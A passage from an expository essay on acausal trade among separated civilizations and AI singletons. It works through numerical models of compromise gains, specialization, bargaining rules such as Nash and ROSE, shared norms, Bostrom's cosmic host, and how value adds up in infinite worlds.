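Treutlein also considers returns that diminish faster. Suppose each region has *r* units of resources, and *y* units devoted to a set of values produce log *y* units of value (using the natural logarithm). Each set of values has at least one unit in every region, so its value there never falls below zero. The best compromise is for each singleton to devote *pr* units to its own values and (1 − *p*)*r* to the other type's. The gain is

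(*p* × log(*pr*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)*r*)) ÷ (*p* × log *r*) − 1.

Cooperation stops when the other type becomes too unlikely. One more unit for the other type, which has only one unit so far, adds value at a rate of 1, discounted by 1 − *p*. Taking it from the *r* − 1 units already devoted to one's own values loses value at a rate of 1/(*r* − 1), weighted by *p*. Giving is worthwhile if 1 − *p* is greater than *p*/(*r* − 1), which simplifies to

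(1 − *p*) × *r* > 1.

With 100 units, trade therefore continues until the chance that another singleton holds the other values falls to 1%, and with a billion units, until it falls to one in a billion. (Treutlein's paper prints the condition as *p* ≤ 1/*r*, which would rule out trade in every case that it plots.)

| Probability that another singleton shares one's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns, 100 units | Gain with logarithmic returns, a billion units |
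|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With a billion units, the gain is roughly proportional to the chance of finding the other type. The double decrease almost disappears because giving the other type less hardly reduces the value it gets. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each singleton cuts the other type's share from half to a tenth, but the value of that share falls only from 20.0 to 18.4. In the square-root case, the same change in *p* cuts the value from 7.07 to 1.10.

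The difference between 93% and 41% means little, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts, and here zero is arbitrarily set at the value of a single unit of resources. How quickly the gain falls as *p* rises is more informative. Measured in units of value, the gain with a billion units falls from 9.7 to 1.7 between the first row and the last, a factor of less than 6. With square-root returns, it falls from 2.07 to 0.055, a factor of about 37.

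Treutlein connects the logarithmic case to Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", an outcome that a wide range of people today would strongly prefer to the present and that would leave almost nobody worse off. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources.

An article also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* explains why such a prospect could make people less greedy. Suppose two actors each hold half of all resources and have logarithmic values. If the total grows by 50%, an actor who keeps half gains 0.41 units of value, and one who takes 90% gains 0.99. An actor maximizing expected value would try to take 90% even at a 50% risk of gaining nothing. If the total grows a thousandfold, an actor who keeps half gains 6.9 units, and one who takes 90% gains 7.5. A risk of failure above about 8% then makes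 the attempt a bad idea.

The difference between getting half and getting 90% is 0.59 units in both cases. It matters less after a thousandfold expansion only because so much else is at stake. If both actors were sure of their new wealth, they would have as much reason to fight over shares as before. The article acknowledges a version of this problem and says its argument depends on the actors facing effectively a single decision about the whole expansion.

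Separated singletons might care far more about getting some share of each other's regions than about whether that share is 50% or 60%. Without cooperation, A gets almost nothing in the regions that B-singletons control. If each region has a billion units of resources and A's returns are logarithmic, half of a region is worth 97% as much to A as all of it. The size of the share matters more to singletons with linear values, for whom 60% is worth a fifth more than 50%.

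### Universes that specialize

Singletons with linear values could still gain a lot if their regions are good at producing different things. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, argues that each universe should produce whatever it makes most efficiently compared with the rest of the multiverse. Some universes may have different physics and no atoms, and some of these may be much better than ours at making what we want. Ours may be especially good at making something else, which he calls "diamonds". If acausal cooperation works, he expects our descendants to fill most of the universe with diamonds, and others elsewhere to make what our descendants value. As in the donation circle, a universe needn't benefit the same universes that benefit it.

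How much this gains depends on where singletons with each set of values live. Suppose half of all regions yield 3 units of A or 1 of B per unit of resources, and the other half yield 1 of A or 3 of B. Half of the singletons hold A and half hold B. If every region makes what it is best at, A gets an average of 150 units per region. The selfish result varies:

| Where A-singletons live | Average A per region if all are selfish | Gain from specializing |
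|---|---|---|
| all in regions good for B | 50 | 200% |
| half in each kind of region | 100 | 50% |
| all in regions good for A | 150 | none |

The last row may be more realistic than it looks. A civilization's environment shapes its values, so civilizations may tend to want things that are easy to make where they live. If so, they would already specialize without cooperating.

Unlike a gradual split, specialization changes all at once when doubt passes a threshold. An A-singleton in a region that is good for B gives up 1 unit of A for every 3 units of B it makes. Under the same symmetry as before, this is worthwhile if 3 × (1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* < 0.75. Below that threshold, each such region should make only B, and above it, each singleton should make only what it wants. With a tenfold advantage, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

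A singleton also has to find out what its region is relatively good at, which requires knowing about regions it can't observe. It might notice some advantages from inside, such as an unusual number of black holes. But in the standard model of cosmology, our universe looks much the same everywhere on scales above about 250 million light years, so its distant regions probably contain similar materials. They may differ more in their inhabitants. For instance, a singleton surrounded by quarrelling neighbours could be well placed to make peace, and one in an empty region could fill it with a single product.

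Universes with other physics might differ much more, but they are harder to study. String theory suggests something like 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations of physical parameters, and small changes in the parameters may completely change what a universe contains. A singleton could simulate a random sample of these universes, but it would need accurate simulations and some idea of which universes are common. If it misjudged this, it might use a galaxy's worth of resources on something that others can make with far fewer.

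Even a singleton that knows its advantage might not profit much from it. Stein-Perlman gives the example of someone who badly wants a particular QR code to exist in our universe. Anyone here could make the code, so competition would push its price down to the cost of making it. He also thinks the market comparison may be misleading, because singletons might instead all pursue one combined set of values.

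Stein-Perlman expects specialization to matter more than goods that serve several values at once. He suspects that rigid goals, such as maximizing paperclips and maximizing happiness, rarely have a useful compromise. Emery Cooper, one of the experts he asked, disagreed. She expects shared goods to be important because many values involve groups of complex minds, which can share the resources they require and are partly compatible. She also finds it plausible that universes with different physics should specialize heavily. DiGiovanni called specialization a sort of baseline policy for acausal trade, though other economic considerations might justify departing from it. Both were commenting off the cuff, and nobody seems to have estimated the gains from specialization or from shared goods.

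### How much weight on distant civilizations' values

These models leave open how much cooperation should change what we do. Finnveden (2023) tries to quantify this in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. He mainly considers efforts to make misaligned AI treat distant civilizations better, for example by making sure it isn't spiteful or unwilling to compromise.

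He compares benefiting our own values by *x* units with benefiting a random civilization's values by 1 unit. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and another civilization's, where 1 means we care about benefits to its values as much as about benefits to our own. Without cooperation, helping the random civilization is worth *f* to us, so we should help it only if *x* is below *f*.

With ECL, either choice is evidence that linked civilizations choose similarly. If we help ourselves, they are more likely to help themselves, which is worth something to us only as far as our values overlap. If we help a random civilization, they are more likely to do that too, and each time they do it is worth *f* to us. Let *a* be the average strength of our link to other civilizations, weighted by how much of our values they share, and *b* the average weighted by how much they don't share. His model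 then implies that ECL multiplies the value of helping random civilizations by

1 + ((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × (*b* ÷ *a*).

Finnveden estimates that *f* is about 18%. He assumes a one-third chance that he would end up with fairly simple values, such as caring only about pleasure, and assumes that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise, he expects to have complex values and to care about benefits to other civilizations' values 10% as much as benefits to his own. He guesses that *b* is a third of *a*, though he says he feels clueless about it. The multiplier is then about 2.5, so the weight on a random civilization's values rises from 18% to about 45% of the weight on our own.

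He expects that, after more thought, he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The multiplier depends heavily on how much we already cared about others. If *f* were 1% and *b* still a third of *a*, ECL would make helping others 34 times as valuable, but if *f* were 50%, it would make helping them only a third more valuable. ECL adds a similar amount of concern in each case, which makes a big difference only to someone who had little before.

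The calculation leaves out civilizations run by misaligned AI. Finnveden thinks including them wouldn't double the result, because they probably aren't much more numerous than the others and the argument that our choices are linked to theirs is weaker. The calculation also assumes that other civilizations have options like ours. If we had an unusually good opportunity to help others, our sacrifice would be evidence of less valuable help in return.

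Giving alien values more weight also makes human extinction somewhat less bad. If neighbours would use 84% of the resources we left behind, and we value their achievements 18% as much as our own, then by the earlier loss formula, never expanding loses 85% of the value at stake. Raising the weight to 45% lowers the loss to 62%. Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion with his own numbers. He would be surprised if ECL justified giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own, and he doubts that ECL makes preventing extinction less than half as useful as it seemed.

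He is also unsure how much ECL should change people's priorities. People who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering could help each other, and he guesses that one person's choice gives at least 10% as much evidence about what the other group will choose as about what their own group will. He concludes that each group should care at least 10% as much about the other's values as about its own. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* rejects even modest changes of this kind. It accepts that ECL is probably rational in theory, but argues that humans don't seem to meet the conditions under which it would noticeably change their priorities. Finnveden and Oesterheld both think future actors will be better placed to use ECL than we are.

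## Which compromise separated agents could settle on

When an A-singleton and a B-singleton have equal resources and are equally common, an even split is the obvious compromise. Most cases are less symmetrical. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of resources and linear returns, while Bob has 5 units and diminishing returns. If both are selfish, she gets 10 units of value and he gets about 3.2. Many arrangements would be better for both, but Alice would prefer some of them and Bob others.

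Separated agents cannot negotiate, so each has to work out the terms of a compromise alone and hope that the others arrive at the same ones. They need a Schelling point, an option that agents choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it too.

### One exchange rate for everyone

Suppose Alice and Bob both treat one unit of value for Bob as worth *w* units for Alice. Producing *y* units for Bob takes *y*²/2 units of resources, so the next unit takes about *y* more. Each of them therefore produces *w* units for Bob and spends the rest on Alice. In total, Bob gets 2*w* and Alice gets 15 − *w*².

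If *w* is 2, Bob gets 4 and Alice gets 11. If Alice instead uses a rate of 1 and Bob uses 3, Bob still gets 4, but producing it takes 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 units of resources instead of 4. Alice ends up with 10, so she gains nothing from cooperating.

Treutlein proves a general version of this. If values are additive and the trade-offs are smooth, the result is Pareto optimal (nobody can gain without someone else losing) only if everyone maximizes the same weighted sum of utilities. If two agents use different exchange rates, one can produce a little more for Bob and the other a little more for Alice, so that both Alice and Bob gain. The compromise has to be a weighted sum because, as the economist John Harsanyi proved, any goal that respects unanimous preferences has this form.

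Alice's and Bob's rates don't have to match exactly. For a given total for Bob, the waste in this example is a quarter of the squared difference between the rates. If Alice uses 1.6 and Bob uses 2.2, they waste only 0.09 units.

Exact matches matter more when values trade off at a constant rate, because a weighted sum may leave several actions tied. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can each divide one unit of value between them in any way, including by harming one to benefit the other. If one takes 2 for itself and imposes −1 on the other, while the other divides its unit evenly, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. No value is lost overall, but the second agent would have been better off with no deal. Treutlein thinks exact ties are unlikely in practice, and an even division would be a natural way to break them.

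### Adding up normalized values

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities. The weights are hard to choose because utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of one cooperator's utilities by ten doesn't change what that cooperator wants, but it would make them count for ten times as much in the sum.

Oesterheld suggests, among other options, rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended this method in 2020 for a setting that resembles voting, where it gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result.

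Treutlein objects that normalizing utilities by their variance can leave some parties worse off than they would be without a compromise. This happens to Alice if we treat every way of dividing the resources as equally likely. Her utility then has 2.5 times the standard deviation of Bob's, so one unit for Bob counts as much as 2.5 for her. The resulting compromise gives Bob 5 units and Alice 8.75, less than the 10 she gets by being selfish.

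Other ways of normalizing can hurt Bob instead. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong suggested setting each agent's utility to 0 at the outcome without a deal and to 1 at its best possible outcome, then maximizing the sum. Alice can get at most 15, and Bob about 7.6. The exchange rate is then 1.12, which gives Alice 13.75 and Bob 2.2.

An agent might still accept a rule that hurts it in its actual position if it could just as easily have been in the position that benefits. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, by Lukas Gloor, gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza. If neither knows in advance who will be hungrier, both can do better on average by agreeing that the hungrier one will get more. But Gloor doubts that this works for separated agents, because most people already have some idea of whether their values would gain from such a rule. If someone commits because they expect to gain, that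 isn't evidence that those who expect to lose will commit too.

Treutlein similarly argues that however little agents know, they have some beliefs about whether a trade will benefit them, and rational agents won't join one they expect to lose from. This condition for joining seems right, but it makes the terms depend on what each agent would get without trading.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

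The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome without a deal. For Alice and Bob, it maximizes

(15 − *w*² − 10) × (2*w* − √10).

The maximum, at *w* ≈ 1.92, is the compromise from the earlier example, in which Alice gains about 1.3 and Bob about 0.7.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also starts from the disagreement point, but gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could get. If both spent everything on Alice, she would gain 5, and if both spent everything on Bob, he would gain about 4.5. The solution gives each of them 19% of their largest gain, with *w* at about 2.01.

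| Rule | Value of one unit for Bob, in units for Alice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | none | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Armstrong's normalized sum | 1.12 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.01 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal variance | 2.50 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

Both gain as long as *w* is between about 1.58 and 2.24. If Alice followed Nash and Bob followed Kalai–Smorodinsky, they would waste only about 0.002 units of resources, so here it hardly matters which of the two each adopts. (The two solutions nearly coincide if we define the largest possible gain more narrowly, as the most one side can get without making the other worse off than it would be with no deal.)

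Treutlein favours the Nash solution as a Schelling point, partly because it follows from a few plausible axioms. It gives everyone at least what they would have had without a compromise, and nobody could gain more without someone else losing. Rescaling someone's utilities or relabelling the parties doesn't change the result. The last axiom can take several forms. In one, removing options that nobody would have chosen leaves the result the same. In another, if some parties fix their payoffs and the others renegotiate, they reach the same terms.

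The Nash solution also emerges from a model of haggling in which two parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is some chance that the talks collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the terms they reach approach the Nash solution.

Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution consider it fairer than the Nash solution, because a party should do better in the bargain when its best possible outcome improves. Treutlein replies that Kalai–Smorodinsky treats parties with the same values badly. Suppose three agents can divide a surplus, and two of them want the same thing. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half of the surplus to the shared goal, as if it had one supporter, while Nash gives it two thirds.

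When supporters are counted, a group might increase its share by describing itself as two groups. Treutlein's version for uncertain agents avoids this by weighting each type by its prior probability, since splitting a type in two leaves the total probability unchanged. The earlier compromise in which everyone agrees that 75% of singletons hold A uses these weights, and it produces 9.2 units of A and 3.9 of B per region. Equal weights for the two types would produce 8.8 units of A and 4.8 of B.

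He also notes that a search finds more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution, though he concedes that Nash's fame and early start may explain this. The number of papers is evidence about economists on Earth, so the simplicity of multiplying gains together is a better reason to expect distant agents to find the same rule.

### Many agreements that support themselves

The Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, so agents with suitable beliefs about one another have no reason to deviate from it. But the same is true of every other outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as selfish behaviour. For Alice and Bob, these outcomes include every exchange rate from 1.58 to 2.24.

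In such an equilibrium, agents must assign a tiny probability to every action that breaks the agreement, because an agent can't calculate what to expect given an action it is certain not to take. Treutlein's proof works however small these probabilities are.

Alice cannot tell from any of this whether to use 1.6 or 2.2. If she believes that Bob will match 1.6 and refuse anything else, 1.6 is best for her, and the same is true of 2.2. She also cannot settle what to believe about Bob before she chooses, because what he does may depend on how she would respond to him, and he is trying to work out what she will do.

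### Threats and the outcome without a deal

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what happens if the talks fail. Separated agents hold no talks, so it is unclear what their disagreement point should be. The natural choice is selfish behaviour, which Alice and Bob used.

In 1953 John Nash proposed an alternative in which each party chooses its fallback to improve its position in the bargain. In one of Treutlein's examples, two parties, here called Carol and Dan, each get 3 if both are selfish, and the Nash solution based on this outcome gives them 4 each. But Dan also has an option that would reduce his own payoff to 2 and Carol's to −3. If he makes this his fallback, the Nash solution gives him 4.75 and Carol 2.5, which is less than she would get if nobody cooperated.

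Even this outcome is a dependency equilibrium, because Carol may believe that Dan will carry out his threat unless she complies. Singletons could be in the same position without exchanging messages. If an A-singleton wants to prevent suffering, a B-singleton could create suffering in its own region, and each might predict what the other would do.

Treutlein doubts that threats should count. Humans often can't commit to carrying them out, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to resist coercion. Evidential reasoning also discourages threats, as it does commitment races, because similar agents would make them too. If everyone can threaten equally well, the compromise stays the same, and the threats only make failure to agree worse. But not everyone is equally vulnerable. An agent that wants paperclips can't end up with fewer than zero, whereas for one that hates suffering there may be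 no limit to how bad things can get. The paperclip agent might well prefer rules under which threats count.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses the CoCo value, a solution in which threats are central. The players split into two opposing coalitions, and each coalition tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's. If Carol and Dan could pay each other in a common currency, they would divide their best total of 8. Dan's harmful option would put him 5 units ahead of Carol, so the CoCo value would give him 6.5 and her 1.5.

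Treutlein points to the ROSE value, a solution proposed in 2022, as a promising way to limit the influence of threats. Under the ROSE value, giving players buttons that can destroy value doesn't change anyone's payoff, however powerful the buttons are.

Resisting threats can have awkward results. Suppose Bob has baked some bread and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. Refusing to sell looks like a threat to destroy something valuable, so according to one critic, the ROSE value would have Alice pay him just one cent. If the ingredients cost him a dollar, he won't bake again. The critic suggests they agree on a price before he bakes. If Alice is certain to want the bread, she can promise to pay $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does.

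Separated agents can't negotiate in advance, but they could follow the terms they would have agreed to beforehand. They would then have to choose the same earlier moment for that hypothetical agreement. The ROSE value also remains open to some conditional threats, and it can give more than one answer to the same bargaining problem, which is a serious drawback for agents who need to find the same answer without communicating.

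### Groups that do better alone

A compromise is also unstable if some parties could do better by leaving the others out. In another of Treutlein's examples, Carol, Dan and a third agent, Erin, each get 3 if they are selfish. Carol and Dan can help Erin a lot, but she can do little for them. The Nash solution gives Carol and Dan 4.33 each and Erin 5.67, but Carol and Dan could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't solve the problem, because it also gives Erin the largest gain. One stable outcome gives Carol and Dan 5 each and leaves Erin with her original 3.

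Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists when values are additive, as long as agents who leave the compromise expect the worst from the remaining agents. He excludes outright threats by limiting the remaining agents to actions that would be efficient for some coalition. If the remaining agents instead behave selfishly, there may be no stable outcome.

He shows this with different payoffs. Suppose that when all three are selfish, Carol and Dan get 5 each and Erin gets 15, because their separate projects happen to benefit her. Carol and Dan have a shared goal that would give them 8 each, but pursuing it would leave Erin with only 5. Erin won't accept less than 15 and the other two won't accept less than 8 each, so no available outcome satisfies all three.

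Treutlein concludes that selfish behaviour may be the wrong disagreement point. He suggests using what each agent could secure if the others formed whichever efficient coalitions were worst for it, which here would be 5 for everyone. Erin could then no longer insist on the 15 she gets when Carol and Dan don't cooperate, and an outcome of 8 each for Carol and Dan and 5 for Erin would be stable. But this change alone doesn't make the Nash solution stable. Starting from 5 each, the Nash solution gives Carol and Dan 7 each and Erin 11, so Carol and Dan would still do better on their own.

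Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a version of Nash bargaining in which what a coalition could get alone limits which compromises are acceptable, but isn't subtracted from the payoffs as a disagreement point is. Such a limit would rule out giving Carol and Dan only 7 each. Ray and Vohra developed the theory for bargaining in general, and applying it to separated agents would still require each agent to know which coalitions the others could form.

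Coalitions also threaten the arrangement in which strong singletons help weak ones that can never repay them. Linked decisions give an A-singleton a reason not to exclude the weak, but this evidential reasoning protects unpopular values less well. The A-singleton already knows that it doesn't hold B, so excluding everyone who holds B because they are hard to benefit or have little to offer gives it no reason to expect others to exclude those who hold A.

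### Rules of thumb

Nobody can work out the ideal weights for all the values in the multiverse, so CLR's post recommends simpler rules, which it calls cooperation heuristics. One is to help other cooperators' values when they gain a lot and you lose little, and to avoid harming those values for a small gain.

In the running example, a crude rule like this would do quite well. If A and B are equally common and every singleton gives 4 of its 100 units to the other side, A gets an average of about 5.9 units per region, compared with 5 if all singletons are selfish and 7.07 if they split their resources evenly. Giving away 4% therefore achieves 43% of the possible gain, and giving away 10% achieves 64%.

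Gloor worries most that people will misjudge which rule they are following, a mistake he calls "superrationalizing". He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other values share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual. The Straightforwardists might decide to think only roughly about what other agents want and to support whatever is popular. They expect everyone else to do the same, which would suit them. The Complicatedists might decide to take special care of neglected values. But each group chose its rule because of its own situation, so neither should expect the other to choose the same one.

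A moderate bias of this kind needn't be disastrous. Suppose every singleton in the running example counts its own values twice as heavily as the other side's. It then spends 80 units on its own values and 20 on the others', and A gets an average of about 6.7 units per region, which preserves over 80% of the gain from an even split. The danger is greater for values that are rare or hard to benefit, since they may lose out every time if everyone just does things that are good for most cooperators.

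Gloor proposes a practical procedure for humans:

- Start with the values found on Earth among people who take this kind of cooperation seriously, weighted by their numbers and influence.
- Correct for historical accidents, perhaps with surveys of moral intuitions, since some values may be popular only because of who started a movement.
- Find out what each set of values recommends, and use chance to decide when to study the less familiar ones.
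- Change or drop projects that harm other cooperators, and look for changes that would help them cheaply.
- Work on whatever you are unusually good at compared with other cooperators.

He also suggests setting aside an hour each month to look for easy ways to benefit a randomly chosen set of values.

Gloor argues that including more values in a plan for cooperating across the multiverse isn't always better, so ignoring alien values may not be a mistake. Each additional partner takes time to understand and gets a share of everyone's attention. If humans mainly promote the values they know, they can expect aliens to do the same, so those who understand each set of values will promote it. This is plausible for values that arise in many places, but a value that exists on only one planet would get little help from elsewhere, even if everyone followed the rule carefully.

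### Shared norms instead of separate deals

According to the idea of "acausal normalcy", from 2023, a civilization should work out which norms a wide range of civilizations could accept and follow those, rather than model and bargain with distant trading partners one at a time. Moral philosophy already does something similar. On this view, the results would be much less strange than most stories about acausal trade, and would include familiar values such as honesty and nonviolence.

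Respect for boundaries is the main candidate. Cells have membranes, people have skin and homes, and states have borders. Living things of any kind may need some separation between inside and outside, so a norm against crossing these boundaries without consent might be common. For a civilization, this norm could mean not visiting another's planet uninvited, or not filling the other's region with copies of itself.

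Supporters also use Payor's lemma, a result in logic, to argue that agents can settle on a norm by reasoning, without simulating each other endlessly. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and suppose the agents will follow it once they can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". If *x* is provable, this conditional statement is provable too, because it follows from *x*. The agents would then follow the norm, making *x* true. This reasoning proves the conditional statement, so the agents follow the norm.

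The argument is valid, but it works equally well for any norm that the agents are prepared to adopt on this condition, whether that norm is to give away 4 units or 99. Like the theorem about dependency equilibria, it shows how an agreement can support itself but not which agreement to expect.

Respecting boundaries is a simple norm that many minds might find. But civilizations with no contact can't cross each other's physical borders, so the norm forbids very little between them. It might also conflict with what some of them care about most. For example, a civilization devoted to preventing suffering may not accept a norm that protects cruelty within a neighbour's borders. A civilization that knows it is stronger than all the others also has less reason to accept limits. Even supporters of such norms don't expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

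### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) applies a similar idea to the creation of superintelligence. He suggests that there may be a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements form norms. If so, we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms and contributes to the wider community. It might be selfish to care only about life on Earth, and arrogant to insist that our own norms always prevail.

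In earlier notes, he recommended modesty and a willingness to learn, and suggested securing resources that could later come under the host's norms. He also hoped that a superintelligence would look after the humans who made it, for whom a small share of its resources might do a lot of good.

The prudential reason is strongest if members of the host can reach us or control our surroundings. A host permanently out of contact can't reward or punish anyone directly, so its norms would matter to a singleton only for moral reasons, or because following them is evidence that others do too.

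*What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It argues that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AI systems will want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether different minds come to think alike.

We can study only one civilization, our own. Suppose that before looking at Earth, we considered every fraction of civilizations sharing a norm equally likely. Finding the norm on Earth raises the probability that any other given civilization has it from 50% to 67%, but raises the probability that at least nine in ten have it only from 10% to 19%. Finding the norm in a hundred human cultures adds much less evidence than a hundred independent observations would, since the cultures all share one evolutionary history and many have influenced each other.

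Our norms may also depend on conditions that don't hold between separated civilizations. Humans who break promises often have to face the people they cheated, or lose their reputation with others. But no civilization can punish another beyond its cosmic event horizon. So even if many civilizations share a norm that spread on Earth because groups enforced it, they might not follow it when dealing with distant strangers.

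A better argument for shared norms would be that every civilization has to solve certain problems, such as how to divide resources without fighting, and that only a few solutions work. This argument wouldn't depend on Earth being typical, but we would still have to show that civilizations apply those solutions to others they will never meet.

Until someone makes that case, a superintelligence told to obey the host would have to guess what the host wants, and humans would find it hard to check the guess. The more the superintelligence defers, the more it loses if the guess is wrong. An A-singleton that uses 4 of its 100 units on what it believes the host wants gives up 0.2 of the 10 units of A it could have produced, while one that uses 99 gives up 9.

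## Adding up value over very large or infinite worlds

Treutlein's model has a finite number of singletons, but the real number may be infinite. Suppose the 1,001 singletons in the running example are only the nearest members of an infinite series, and half of the series holds A. The total amount of A is then infinite whether the A-singleton uses its 100 units of resources well or wastes them.

Bostrom's 2011 paper *Infinite Ethics* discusses the problem of adding up value in an infinite world. Adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite total unchanged, so anyone who ranks acts by the total value of the world would have to call saving a galaxy and destroying one equally good. If the world contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, its total value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

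A causal decision theorist can often avoid the problem. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, under many extensions of total views to infinite worlds, someone who can affect only a finite part of the world can reason as if only that part existed. They add that our actions would have infinite effects in some improbable physical scenarios, and that nobody has solved the problems these scenarios create.

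An evidential decision theorist can't ignore the rest of the world so easily. *On infinite ethics* points out that an agent can influence infinitely many places acausally as well as causally. If every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs infinitely often, infinitely many exact copies of the A-singleton make the same choice it does. If all singletons are linked and split their resources evenly, each region yields 7.07 units of A, compared with an average of 5 if they are all selfish. The total is infinite in both cases, so ordinary arithmetic treats the two outcomes as equal.

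### Comparing region by region

In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule that *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) calls Catching Up. The rule compares two worlds by adding up the value inside ever larger regions centred on you. One world is better if, beyond some size of region, its total is always higher. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius later adapted the rule to acts by using the expected value in each region.

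In a region with a large number *n* of singletons, an even split yields about 7.07*n* units of A and selfishness yields about 5*n*, so splitting is still better. The rule is also sensitive to small differences. If two worlds are identical except that one contains an extra happy person, that world has more total value in every region large enough to include that person.

But the result can depend on the shape of the expanding region we sum over. Suppose singletons are spread along an endless line, and a policy adds 3 units of value at every location to the left of a starting point and removes 2 at every location to the right. If we expand the region equally in both directions, the policy gains 1 unit for every two locations. If we expand it twice as fast to the right, the policy loses 1 unit for every three. Expanding symmetrically seems more natural, but nothing about the value at these locations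 makes it correct. In other cases, the option with the higher total may keep changing forever as the region expands, and then the rule doesn't rank the options.

The rule also conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it contains the same people and each of them is better off. Suppose a world contains infinitely many people with a welfare of 10 and infinitely many with −10, and nine of every ten people in each large region are happy, so the average there is 8. In a second world, the same people each have one more unit of welfare, but they live in different places, so only one in ten in each large region is happy and the average is −7. Catching Up ranks the first world above the second, though everyone is better off in the second.

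Separate universes and quantum branches cause a further difficulty. No distance is defined between them and us, so a region that keeps growing around our galaxy never includes them.

### Densities and weights

Another fix is to compare the density of value, the average per region as the regions grow without limit. By this standard, splitting evenly beats selfishness by 7.07 to 5. However, finite changes don't affect the density, so an A-singleton that acts alone, with no links to others, leaves it the same whether it fills a galaxy with happy people or tortures everyone in it. The density also depends on how the regions grow.

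We could instead give each place a weight that shrinks quickly enough for the total to be finite. Suppose each successive region counts half as much as the one before. A selfish A-singleton then gets 10 units from its own region and expects 5 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 5 from all the others combined. Its own region supplies two thirds of the total, even though there are infinitely many regions.

Discounting value by distance can reverse the case for cooperation. If everyone is perfectly linked, the A-singleton loses 2.93 units at home by splitting evenly and gains an average of 2.07 in each other region. If weights halve at each step, the other regions have a combined weight of 1, so splitting loses 0.86 overall. If weights fall by only 1% at each step, the combined weight is 99 and splitting gains about 202. Whether splitting is worthwhile therefore depends on the discount rate, and it is hard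 to see why anyone's pain should matter less because they live farther away.

UDASSA, a more principled proposal, weights a place by the length of the shortest computer program that picks it out. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights don't depend directly on distance, but they do depend on the choice of programming language. If a place takes ten more bits to specify in one language than in another, its weight is about a thousand times smaller in the first.

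Bostrom has also explored hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Multiplying a positive infinite hyperreal by ten, or adding 1 to it, gives a larger number. But the result of a comparison can still depend on the order in which we add up the places, so hyperreals don't remove the difficulty that the line of singletons illustrates.

### Weighting quantum branches

On the many-worlds view, each quantum branch has its own weight, called its measure, which is the squared size of its amplitude. The measures of all branches add up to 1. If a device shows "up" with measure 0.9 and "down" with measure 0.1, physicists who run it many times see "up" about 90% of the time, rather than the 50% that counting the two outcomes equally would predict.

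Counting branches also gives no stable number. Branches separate gradually, and interactions with stray particles keep dividing them, so the count depends on how finely we distinguish them. Suppose the A-singleton lets the device decide whether to spend everything on A or on B. Weighted by measure, its region yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 units of A. Counting the two branches equally would give an average of 5. If someone in the "down" branch measured enough irrelevant particles to divide it into a million branches, the average by count would fall almost to zero, although the measures of those million branches would still add up to 0.1.

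Branching alone therefore doesn't make the total infinite. If there is a limit to how much value a single branch can contain, the weighted total stays within that limit too.

Measure also affects the terms of trade between branches. Suppose people survive the invention of advanced AI in branches with a total measure of 0.1, and AIs take over in the other 0.9. If the AIs spare one planet in each of their branches, the survivors have to give up nine planets in each of theirs to match.

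Physicists and philosophers still disagree about why measure should guide expectations and choices the way probability does. But anyone proposing a rule based on counting would have to specify which count to use and explain why experimental results don't fit the rule.

### The evidentialist's wager

Large numbers of agents may matter even to someone who thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, you can take box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A 99% reliable predictor has put ten doses in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and none otherwise.

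Taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B, whatever B contains, so the stakes for causal decision theory are one life. For evidential decision theory, taking only B has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives, so the stakes are 8.8 lives.

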